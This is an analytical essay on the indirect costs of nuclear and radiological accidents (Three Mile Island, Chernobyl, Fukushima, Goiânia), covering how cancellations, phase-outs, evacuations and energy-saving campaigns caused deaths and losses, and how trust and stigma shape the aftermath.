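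Three Mile Island's effect on plants already under construction is much better supported. Koomey and Hultman themselves accept that the new rules raised costs and caused delays. The fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years. The minimum construction time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 may have been too far along in 1979 to change easily, while builders could still alter later ones fairly easily. Utilities that slowed work because they did not need the power could also have produced this pattern, so it is weak evidence on its own.

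*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a draft paper mainly about Chernobyl, cites research on construction costs, including a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that identified licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory modifications as significant causes of the long rise in costs. This supports the case against regulation in general, but it does not show how much of the rise came from rules made after the accident, since both costs and the number of rules were already increasing before it.

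The cancellations after March 1979 are the hardest to explain. Several utilities openly blamed the accident. The group that dropped four planned reactors in Ohio said the accident had intensified political and regulatory uncertainty, and the chairman of Northern States Power said its co-owners had considered the accident when they abandoned the Tyrone plant in Wisconsin. These statements are evidence that the accident influenced the decisions, but a utility that has wasted tens of millions of dollars would naturally prefer to blame regulators rather than its own forecasts. The accident probably hastened some cancellations and was the deciding factor in others. There is no good basis for attributing all 16 early cancellations to it, let alone every later one.

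### Compared with what would have happened anyway

To work out how much an accident added to a decline, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the accident. Nobody can observe that, and small changes in the estimate can greatly change the answer.

Suppose an industry has 100 plants and would have closed five a year even without an accident, leaving none after 20 years. After an accident, it closes ten a year instead. It then produces 500 plant-years of output rather than 1,000, so the accident caused a loss of 500 plant-years. An analyst who assumes that all 100 plants would otherwise have run for the full 20 years will estimate the loss at 1,500 plant-years, three times the actual figure.

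Hastening a decline in nuclear construction can save money. When the New York State Power Authority cancelled its Greene County reactor, it had already spent $147 million, and the EPRI Journal expected closing the project to cost another $30 million. If the plant's rising cost would have forced the authority to give up a few years later anyway, it would have lost that $177 million with or without the accident, and stopping early saved it from spending more on a plant it would never finish.

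Causes can also overlap, so that their shares add up to more than the total loss. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor and new safety rules after an accident delay it by a year, the delay costs $50 million at an interest rate of 5% and $150 million at 15%. At the higher rate, the accident caused the full $150 million, because there would have been no delay without it. High interest rates caused $100 million of that loss, because the delay would have cost only $50 million at the normal rate of 5%. Both statements are correct, but adding the two amounts gives $250 million for a loss of $150 million. Much of the dispute over Three Mile Island may involve this kind of overlap, since the new rules came just as borrowing became most expensive.

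Comparisons with other countries help a little. Koomey and Hultman note that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. This suggests that reactors were becoming harder to build everywhere. However, the accident affected those countries too, because their regulators and voters had heard about it.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. In their working paper, they argue that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. Starting from an ambition of the period, 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, they conclude that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and $14 trillion in health costs. But when the accident happened, US utilities had only 124 plants under construction or on order, and the number was shrinking. If orders would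 have stayed near zero without the accident, as Hultman and Koomey's evidence suggests, the accident accounts for a small share of those deaths. An analyst can fairly attribute the safety changes, the pause in licensing and the idle years of Unit 1 to Three Mile Island. The reactors that utilities never ordered belong in a separate estimate, with a very wide range that starts close to zero.

### Chernobyl and the reactors not built

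Chernobyl was a far worse accident. On 26 April 1986 explosions destroyed a reactor in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire in the open core spread radioactive material over much of Europe for more than a week. The emergency response and decontamination involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after the accident.

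Makarin and colleagues compare the average yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the simplest version of the comparison, growth fell by 0.30 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.70 a year in the 15 countries classed as democracies in 1985, and hardly changed in the other 19. When they allow for national income or for each country's own trend, growth falls in both groups, but three to four times as much in the democracies.

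The paper's worldwide total of 389 missing reactors is 0.301 multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years. These reactors would have roughly doubled the world's fleet, which had 363 operating reactors in 1985. The 95% confidence interval around 0.301 is wide, running from about 0.05 to 0.55, or roughly 70 to 710 reactors. The same calculation using the versions with controls would give about 790 or 880 missing reactors.

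The bigger problem is that the method assumes countries would have kept adding reactors at their earlier average rate for nearly four decades if Chernobyl had not happened. News of Chernobyl reached every country, so there is no unaffected group to show whether growth would have slowed anyway. The democracies were also richer, already had most of the world's reactors, and faced slower growth in demand. Because the study counts operating reactors rather than orders, later closures also lower the measured growth, including those after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

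Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing US reactors to Chernobyl by extending the trend from before the accident, but this baseline is hard to defend. The number of operating US reactors rose steeply until the mid-1980s and stopped rising after Chernobyl. However, reactors open many years after utilities order them. Those that started up in the mid-1980s were ordered in 1973 or earlier, and utilities cancelled everything they ordered later, so the supply of new reactors was about to run out even without Chernobyl. The timing is therefore not strong evidence that Chernobyl mattered and Three Mile Island did not.

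The same delay makes the sudden worldwide drop in 1986 puzzling. If Chernobyl had mainly discouraged new orders, the number of reactors starting up should have fallen several years later. An immediate fall could come only from closures or from delays to plants that were nearly finished. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* is closer to Hultman and Koomey's view that the accident was one factor among several.

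### Fossil-fuel interests

Makarin and colleagues think democracies reacted more strongly because coal, oil and gas interests could use public fear to influence politicians. They test this in two countries.

For the United States, they matched campaign donations to members' votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more money from fossil-fuel firms. The change was concentrated in close votes. Fossil-fuel firms' donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, but this estimate is sensitive to how firms that gave nothing are treated. There was no clear increase among firms that did donate. The share of fossil-fuel firms giving anything rose by about four percentage points.

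Similarly, newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, although fossil-fuel firms did not buy more advertising. The authors suggest that editors wanted to protect future income.

The British evidence is cleaner. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and coal miners had just lost a long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on them. After Chernobyl, the members sponsored by miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches than other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miner-sponsored members did not start talking more about hospitals, clean water or nuclear weapons. This makes it unlikely that they were simply more worried about safety.

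These results are good evidence that rival industries took advantage of the accident, but much weaker evidence that this stopped reactors from being built. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and when Congress voted, the industry had received no orders for eight years. Qian also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. This fits the political explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that countries with plenty of coal or gas have less need of reactors.

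### Years of life lost to air pollution

With fewer reactors, countries burned more fossil fuel, which exposed people to more air pollution. Makarin and colleagues estimate that this led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, including 141 million in the United States. They caution against taking the number literally.

The calculation starts with satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. When China is excluded, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth when a nuclear plant opened. The paper converts this drop into fine-particle pollution and then into life expectancy, and concludes that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. It then multiplies that figure by the 389 missing reactors.

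Every doubt about the 389 therefore also applies to the 318 million. The calculation also assumes that the missing reactors would have been near as many people as existing ones are, and would have displaced as much pollution in the 1980s and 1990s as new plants did after 2001. It also seems to mix units, because the haze estimate is for a whole plant, which may have several reactors, while the 389 counts individual reactors. If the average plant had two reactors, the total would fall by half.

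Still, the direction of the effect is very plausible, and even a few per cent of 318 million would be an enormous loss. The researchers could not subtract the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. They did find an offsetting loss of safety, because democracies kept old plants running when they stopped building new ones. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became nearly four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and older reactors have more accidents.

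### How long the effects lasted

Some effects of Three Mile Island ended quickly. Licensing resumed after about a year, and the undamaged Unit 1 reactor restarted in 1985. According to Physics Today, Unit 1 supplied more than 800,000 homes and shut down on 20 September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. The magazine lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand among the reasons for US reactor closures in general. A 1980 estimate that treated Unit 1 as permanently lost would have overstated the lost output by 34 years' worth.

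Unit 1 is now preparing to reopen as the Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported on 28 September that regulators had found no significant environmental impact. The owner, Constellation, has a $1 billion federal loan and plans to return the 835-megawatt reactor to the grid in 2027, but it still needed NRC approval for an exemption and three licence changes. People still remember the accident, and The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) described continuing local unease in July, but this has not stopped the project. Crane is one of three closed US nuclear plants that are coming back, according to Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026).

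New construction is resuming too. In 2026 the NRC approved the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review. It had issued three construction permits for advanced reactors that year by the time it licensed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Worldwide, nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, and its Senate did not approve a return until September 2026.

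## Fukushima: deaths and costs caused by the response

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. It caused a tsunami that was 13 to 15 metres high at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that kept the reactors cool. Three cores melted, and by 15 March hydrogen explosions had damaged three reactor buildings.

The response to Fukushima is easier to study than the responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, whose effects depend on how many reactors countries would have built without the accidents, which was the hardest thing to estimate. After Fukushima, governments also switched off reactors that were already running, so researchers can see which power stations replaced them and how much electricity use fell.

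### The toll in Fukushima

Most of the people who died that March would have died even if the plant had never existed. The Reconstruction Agency's *復興の現状と今後の取組* (2026), an official summary of the recovery, reports 19,787 dead and 2,549 missing from the whole disaster as of 1 March 2026. The dead include people whose deaths local authorities attribute to the hardship that followed, such as patients whose illnesses worsened in shelters. The agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) reports 3,810 of these "disaster-related" deaths by the end of 2025. The earthquake and tsunami killed the other 16,000 or so directly.

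The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) concluded in 2021 that no harm to the health of Fukushima residents had been documented that was directly attributable to radiation, and that any future increase in cancer was unlikely to be detectable. An undetectable increase could still include some deaths, and *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites a projection of 130 in total. In 2018 the Japanese government also accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.

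The evacuation killed far more people than that. Fukushima prefecture had 2,350 of the disaster-related deaths, 2,112 of them among people aged 66 or older. Miyagi had 932 and Iwate 472, although the tsunami killed many more people in each than in Fukushima. The nuclear evacuation is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the official count does not separate its effects from the other hardships of the disaster. The Tokyo Shimbun, a newspaper, tried to separate them and attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation by March 2015 and 1,368 a year later.

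Many more people lost their homes for years. Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026) gives a peak of 164,865 evacuees from the prefecture in May 2012. Some had fled the tsunami or left without an evacuation order.

In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the accident's cost to 23.4 trillion yen. About 9.2 trillion of that was for compensation, 8 trillion was for dismantling the plant, and the rest was for removing and storing contaminated soil. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) quotes an unofficial estimate by the Japan Center for Economic Research of 35 to 80 trillion yen ($330–750 billion) over forty years.

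Compensation moves money from the plant's owner, and ultimately from taxpayers and electricity customers, to people who have suffered a loss, so a total that includes both the payment and a farmer's lost harvest counts the same loss twice. The wrecked reactors are a direct consequence of the accident, so the cost of dismantling them is not evidence of large secondary consequences. The evacuation is harder to classify as direct or secondary. Nobody could have gone on living beside the plant, but further out the boundary depended on the government's chosen limit of 20 millisieverts a year, and a higher limit would have moved fewer people.

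### Dearer electricity and cold weather

Before the accident, Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. By May 2012 every reactor was off. Power companies brought old coal, gas and oil stations back into use, at an average extra cost of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. They passed part of this cost on to customers. The government also ran campaigns urging everyone to use less electricity.

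Substitution harm is harm from whatever replaces an activity that people abandon after an accident. People in Japan made up for the lost nuclear power partly by using expensive fuel and partly by heating and cooling their homes less. Two studies have tried to count the resulting deaths.

Neidell and colleagues studied electricity prices using monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. They compared each city with itself at the same time of year in different years, after allowing for nationwide changes. Prices rose unevenly because Hokkaido and Kansai had relied on reactors for 44% of their power, while Okinawa had no reactors. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, 33% in Hokkaido and 14% in Okinawa.

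A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%. The reduction came about two months later, when people had seen their bills. More people died when there were more hours below freezing, but heat had no clear effect on deaths. Cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more, with a 10% price rise adding roughly a third to the effect of each hour below freezing.

This implies 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be more than 4,500. An earlier version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated in its abstract that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. A 2022 revision dropped that sentence from the abstract but kept the comparison in the text.

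The comparison depends heavily on extending the result from the cities to the whole country. In the cities alone, the 1,280 deaths are slightly fewer than the 1,362 the paper compares them with (a projected 130 from radiation and the newspaper's figure of 1,232 from the evacuation). People in small towns may live in colder houses than people in big cities, or rely more on kerosene, so the national figure could be too low or too high.

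Some of the price rise would also have happened without the accident, as Okinawa's 14% suggests. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes only about 45% of the national increase to changes in the basic tariff. The rest came from imported fuel prices and a renewable energy levy, which the accident probably did not affect. If deaths rose in proportion to price, the closures would account for about 2,000 of the 4,500. That would still exceed the deaths from radiation and evacuation combined, but by much less.

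### Saving electricity in hot weather

He and Tanaka mainly studied the energy-saving campaign. From 2011 the government set each region a target for reducing summer demand, based mainly on how much nuclear power that region had lost. The targets went up to 15% and averaged 8.2% over five years. Officials particularly wanted people to use less air conditioning, which accounted for nearly half of household electricity use in summer. They advised people to use fans where possible, and otherwise to set the air conditioner to 28°C.

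People largely complied with requests to save electricity, although none were compulsory. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. Across the country, summer electricity use was 14.3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Higher prices can explain only 10–30% of that reduction.

The study used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami had hit hardest. It tested whether hot and cold days killed more people in places and years with higher targets. Without a campaign, one extra day with a mean temperature above 30°C led to 0.093 deaths per 100,000 people in that month and the following two. With the average target, it led to 0.245. Days between 25°C and 30°C also became more dangerous, and there were about 55 of them a year, compared with three above 30°C.

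The total is about 7,710 premature deaths a year, roughly 60% of them in summer. Nearly all the people who died were over 65. Younger adults had more heatstroke too, but they generally recovered.

Several checks support the result. Before 2011, hot weather was no more deadly in the regions that later had high targets. Ambulance calls for heatstroke rose on hot days in places with higher targets, and most of the extra deaths were from heart, circulatory and respiratory disease, as expected from heat. When the researchers randomly shuffled the targets 1,000 times, an effect as large as the real one appeared in about 1% of the shuffles. They found no sign that dirtier air or fewer doctors and nurses were responsible.

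The estimate of 7,710 deaths a year is less certain. It depends on the assumption that the targets had the same effect everywhere and in every year. Judging by the published standard errors, chance alone could move the summer estimate by about a quarter in either direction. The 7,710 deaths are only 0.7% of all deaths in Japan, too few to see in the national totals without a statistical model. If the estimate is right for all five years from 2011 to 2015, the campaign killed more than 38,000 people, about twice as many as the earthquake and tsunami. A claim that large needs support from a second study using different data.

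Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect in summer, so their study does not provide that support. The two results can still both be true. Their method removes anything that changed in a city from one year to the next, including its energy-saving campaign, so it isolates the effect of price, which was largest in winter. The campaign had its largest effect in summer. He and Tanaka's estimate already includes the effect of higher prices, so adding the two totals would count that effect twice.

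These deaths are also hard to value, because the total depends on the method used. He and Tanaka estimate the loss at $10.3 billion a year by counting only the years of life that people over 65 could still expect to live. At the full $8 million per death, the loss would be about $62 billion a year.

### Germany replaces reactors with coal

Germany had 17 reactors when the accident happened. It took eight of them offline almost immediately and never restarted them. Later closures included a ninth reactor in 2015, a tenth in 2017, and the last three in April 2023.

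Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effects of the first ten closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations, then used it to predict how much each station would have produced with and without the closures. By their estimate, the closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year from 2011 to 2017. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of that, net imports about 10 and gas about 8, and lignite (brown coal) replaced most of the rest.

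Burning more coal put more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles into the air. Using each plant's reported emissions, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that this caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. These deaths made up most of the cost in their 2020 working paper:

| Yearly effect of the closures | Cost ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
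| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs and imports | 1.6 |
| Lower nuclear accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| Total, after rounding | 12.2 |

The total depends on how the researchers measured pollution and what value they placed on a life. When they used air monitor readings instead of reported emissions, and counted only people living within 20 km of a fossil-fuel plant, the cost of deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. When they valued each death at $3 million instead of $7.9 million, the whole policy cost $6.4 billion a year. The published version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) replaces the $12.2 billion total with a lower one of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution are still the largest part.

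*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates that the phase-out caused 24,000 deaths over 15 years, or about 1,600 a year. The estimate covers all the closures, including those that might have happened without Fukushima.

How much of this is due to the accident depends on German politics. Protesters had opposed nuclear sites since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl turned many more people against nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lifetimes of the newest reactors, which would have kept some of them open into the 2030s. The Fukushima accident happened only months later. About 250,000 people joined protests, and by May 2011 the government had returned to the 2022 closure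 date.

The accident therefore reversed a recent and unpopular extension of a phase-out that Germany had already agreed. It probably shortened the operation of the newer reactors by about ten years each. Most of the deaths in the years just after 2011 can reasonably be attributed to the accident, since the government would hardly have closed eight reactors that spring without it. Attributing deaths after 2022 to the accident is much more doubtful, because it assumes that the extension would have survived every election in between. In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out.

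### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

Deaths from coal smoke attract little attention because nobody can identify the individual victims. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares them to road deaths, which number more than 3,000 a year in France but provoke less emotion than plane and train accidents. The best-known case of substitution harm involves the choice between driving and flying. It followed an attack, but travellers would face the same choice after an accident.

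After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that 353 more people had died, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes. In a 2006 paper he extended the comparison to twelve months and estimated about 1,600 additional deaths.

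A simple comparison with earlier years cannot adjust for a mild winter or a change in the economy. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, controlled for weather, long-term trends and other factors. They found a larger effect of 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and possibly 2,300 in total.

Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, doubted that large numbers of people switched from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks. They found no clear nationwide increase in driving. Fatal crashes rose mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, and more of them involved alcohol or drugs, so stress may have been the cause. If so, the deaths were still secondary consequences of the attacks, but they were not caused by people driving instead of flying.

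About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so even 1,600 extra deaths are an increase of less than 4%. With a change that small, different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway can easily produce an estimate of 350 extra deaths or 1,000 for the same three months. Some people probably died because they drove instead of flying, but the number is uncertain. New security checks also made short flights slower, which gave people a reason to drive besides fear.

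### What the closures and the evacuation prevented

The harm from a precaution should be weighed against the harm it prevented. This is clearest for the evacuation, since Fukushima residents received low doses of radiation partly because so many of them left. The deaths from moving people should be compared with the deaths that radiation would have caused if they had stayed, which can only be estimated.

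The officials who ordered the evacuation did not know how the accident would end. Reactor buildings were exploding one after another, and a much larger release seemed possible, so an order that looks excessive now may have been sensible on 12 March. This defence is weaker for the separate decision to keep people away for years, because by the summer of 2011 the authorities knew much more about the contamination.

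Many of the evacuation deaths resulted from how the evacuation was carried out. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that at least 60 patients had died by the end of March 2011 from complications of being moved out of hospitals and care homes. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) found that residents of five nursing homes died at about 2.7 times the previous rate after the evacuation. The increase varied greatly between homes and was not clearly related to the distance travelled, which suggests that the care people received on the way and afterwards mattered more. Better plans for moving frail people, or letting some of them shelter where they were, could have saved lives without abandoning the evacuation.

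The same is true of the energy-saving campaign. Nearly all the victims were over 65, so the government could have told older people to leave their air conditioning on and asked everyone else to turn theirs down. The campaign was also meant to prevent blackouts, a benefit that He and Tanaka could not put a price on. With the reactors off, the power might have failed on the hottest afternoons if people had not saved electricity.

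The closures did remove some risk of another meltdown. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident in Germany would have to be to justify the policy. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors ten years early costs about $250 billion over 21 years. If a disaster like Fukushima costs $750 billion, the closures break even only if the chance of one in that time was one in three. With the lower costs in the published version, the required chance falls to between one in ten and one in four. They cite an estimate of a 50% chance of an accident on this scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk was at most a 1% chance over 21 years.

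The case for closing reactors was stronger in Japan, which has frequent earthquakes and had just learned that its sea walls and backup power could fail. But closing all of them added 3.1 trillion yen a year in fuel costs. If another accident would cost 80 trillion yen, the top of the unofficial range, the closures would have to prevent one at least every 26 years to justify that expense. At 35 trillion yen, they would have to prevent one every 11 years. Fukushima was Japan's only disaster of this size in 45 years of running commercial reactors. This comparison leaves out deaths from either choice, and one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Still, closing the plants for inspection and keeping only the most exposed ones shut would be much easier to justify than leaving the whole industry idle for years.

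### Fifteen years later

Japan's complete shutdown did not last, but reactors have restarted slowly. Two reactors at Oi ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and lasting restarts began in August 2015. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, its first restart since the accident. Japan had 54 reactors before the tsunami, and this was the fifteenth to restart. Some of the rest were old and might have closed by now anyway, and others are still waiting for approval from regulators or local politicians.

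South Korea also abandoned its planned nuclear phase-out in 2022, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Germany has not reopened any of its reactors. A government can repeal a phase-out law quickly, but once a reactor's owner has begun to dismantle it, the lost output is very unlikely to return.

The evacuation may also be permanent for some of the people who left Fukushima. The prefecture still had 22,625 evacuees in May 2026, and the Reconstruction Agency's *全国の避難者数* (2026) counted about 25,000 across Japan in August. In March, Jiji Press' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026) reported that evacuation orders remained in seven municipalities and that many evacuees had given up on going home.

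## Lost trust, stigma and lost business

When officials announce that an evacuated town is safe, the people who left have to decide whether to believe them. Shoppers face a similar decision about food from the area. If enough people disbelieve the officials, losses can continue long after the physical danger has gone.

### Why losing trust can be costly

Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on an organisation's judgement about something they cannot check for themselves. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives the example of a listener who leaves the umbrella at home because of a weather forecast. The listener knows nothing about the forecaster personally, but trusts the system that produces forecasts. The research reviewed in the paper suggests that people trust an organisation's advice about a risk if it seems to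 know the subject, care about public safety and be open about what it does.

Losing this trust can lead to deaths if people ignore later warnings. Suppose 1,000 people live below a dam, and a flood would kill one in ten of those who stay. If 900 leave when the authorities warn them, the flood kills ten people. If only 600 leave because an earlier accident has made people doubt the authorities, it kills 40. The 30 extra deaths are secondary consequences of the earlier accident, though they may come years later and be unrelated to the original hazard.

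People may also refuse a useful technology because they distrust whoever vouches for it, and then bear the risks of what they use instead. Or they may accept it only after much more testing than the danger warrants, which takes up laboratory and staff time even if every result is good.

Losing trust can leave people better off, as when they stop relying on a regulator that has been approving unsafe plants. Kasperson and colleagues count lost confidence in institutions among an accident's indirect impacts, but it is mostly a cause of other losses. An analyst who has already counted the 30 deaths below the dam should therefore not also count the distrust that led to them.

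### Is trust easier to destroy than to create?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust builds slowly but a single mishap can destroy it at once. If this is right, one bad accident could undo the trust earned over many years of safe operation.

The evidence came from 103 college students who read 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and rated how far each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White reanalysed the data using all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, students rated the bad news as lowering their trust by 4.73 points and the good news as raising it by 3.07.

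These averages depend on which statements the students read. Employees drunk on the job would alarm almost anyone, whereas a plant that donates to local charities is only mildly reassuring. Among the bad news, falsified records and drunken employees damaged trust most, and a serious accident that the operators brought under control damaged it almost the least. So an accident may damage trust in an organisation less than the negligence or dishonesty that investigators uncover afterwards.

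The students may also have reacted more strongly to bad news because they already disliked nuclear power. Eiser and White tested this by telling people about six good and six bad events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. They and their colleagues found a similar reversal between food colourings and vitamins.

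For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news affected trust more than good news did overall, but most of the British public opposed the technology, and people with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise found that reactions to news about the nuclear and food industries depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry.

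In all of these studies people responded to hypothetical news. Chernobyl allowed a better test, because Eiser and two colleagues happened to have sent out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the accident. They contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 km away, but the change was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. Chernobyl was a distant accident in a foreign industry, so a British one might have changed more minds.

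The type of news matters too. Eiser and White separated single events, such as an accident, from policies that cover many events, such as careful training of all staff. A new experiment on nuclear managers, with a scale from −3 to +3, gave these average changes in trust:

| Type of news | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

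The asymmetry is large for single events but disappears for policies. One reason, Slovic had suggested, is that bad events such as accidents and lies are specific and easy to notice, while it is hard to say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. The experiment had only a few dozen participants, but it suggests that a company cannot easily repair the damage from an accident by publicising its successes, and would do better to adopt rules that constrain its future behaviour. Similarly, the conditions that Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents considered most important for trusting the regulation of modified crops included labelling, public consultation and making companies liable for any damage.

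The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Slovic's. A bad event usually lowers trust more than a good event raises it, particularly if people were already suspicious or undecided. An organisation that people thought well of can survive bad news fairly easily. Eiser and White cite evidence that trust in public institutions fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s and then levelled out, whereas very little would be left by now if every lapse destroyed trust permanently.

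### Trust in Japan after 2011

Fukushima was the kind of accident most likely to destroy trust, because it happened at home and investigators blamed both the operator and its regulators. The public relations firm Edelman surveys well-educated, better-off people in many countries each year. Between its last survey before the accident and its first one afterwards, the share of Japanese respondents who trusted their government fell from about half to about a quarter, and the share who trusted energy companies fell from about three-quarters to less than a third. Not all of the government's loss can be due to the reactors, because it also had to deal with the tsunami, but the energy companies' loss is much easier to attribute to the accident.

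It is harder to say whether trust has recovered. In February 2023 a poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper found a narrow majority in favour of restarting reactors, for the first time since the accident. But fuel had become much more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine, and many people may have decided that Japan needed the electricity even if they trusted the power companies no more than before.

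### Goiânia and the goods nobody had contaminated

Stigma is the shunning of a place, product, firm or technology because it is associated with a hazard. For example, after a radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, buyers avoided many goods that had never been near the radiation.

A private clinic had moved out of its building and left behind a radiotherapy machine. On 13 September two scavengers removed the part that held the radioactive source and broke the source open while trying to dismantle it. The source contained caesium-137 powder that glowed blue in the dark. The scavengers sold the remains to a junkyard, where friends and relatives came to see the glow and took fragments home. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin. About two weeks passed before anyone recognised that radiation was making people ill.

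*The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency and Brazilian experts, reports that 28 people had radiation burns and four people died, all within four weeks of admission to hospital. About 112,000 people were screened for contamination, and 249 tested positive. Of these, 120 had contamination only on their shoes or clothes.

The anthropologist John Petterson visited Goiânia in November 1987 and again the following spring. Newspapers had reported the accident by 28 September, but according to Petterson (1988), in *Goiania Incident Case Study*, the panic began on 1 October with an emotional and exaggerated television broadcast from São Paulo. Although the authorities tried to discourage people from coming to be screened, about 125,800 had come by April 1988. Of the first 60,000, about 5,000 had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea,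 but none of those 5,000 was contaminated.

Elsewhere in Brazil, hotels turned away people from Goiânia, bus drivers and airline pilots refused to carry them, and people threw stones at cars with the city's number plates. Business suffered as well:

| What fell | At its worst | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholesale prices of the state's farm products | Down by up to 50% within two weeks | Back to about 90% of normal by January 1988, with little change by April |
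| Prices of clothes, textiles and other manufactured goods | Down by about 40% | Retail sales recovered quickly after firms changed the labels |
| Hotel bookings in Goiânia | About 40% of rooms empty for six weeks | Near normal by April |
| Hotel bookings at Caldas Novas, a hot-spring resort an hour away | Down by 30–40% | Normal by the end of the second month |
| House prices close to the contaminated sites | Very steep fall | Partial recovery by April |

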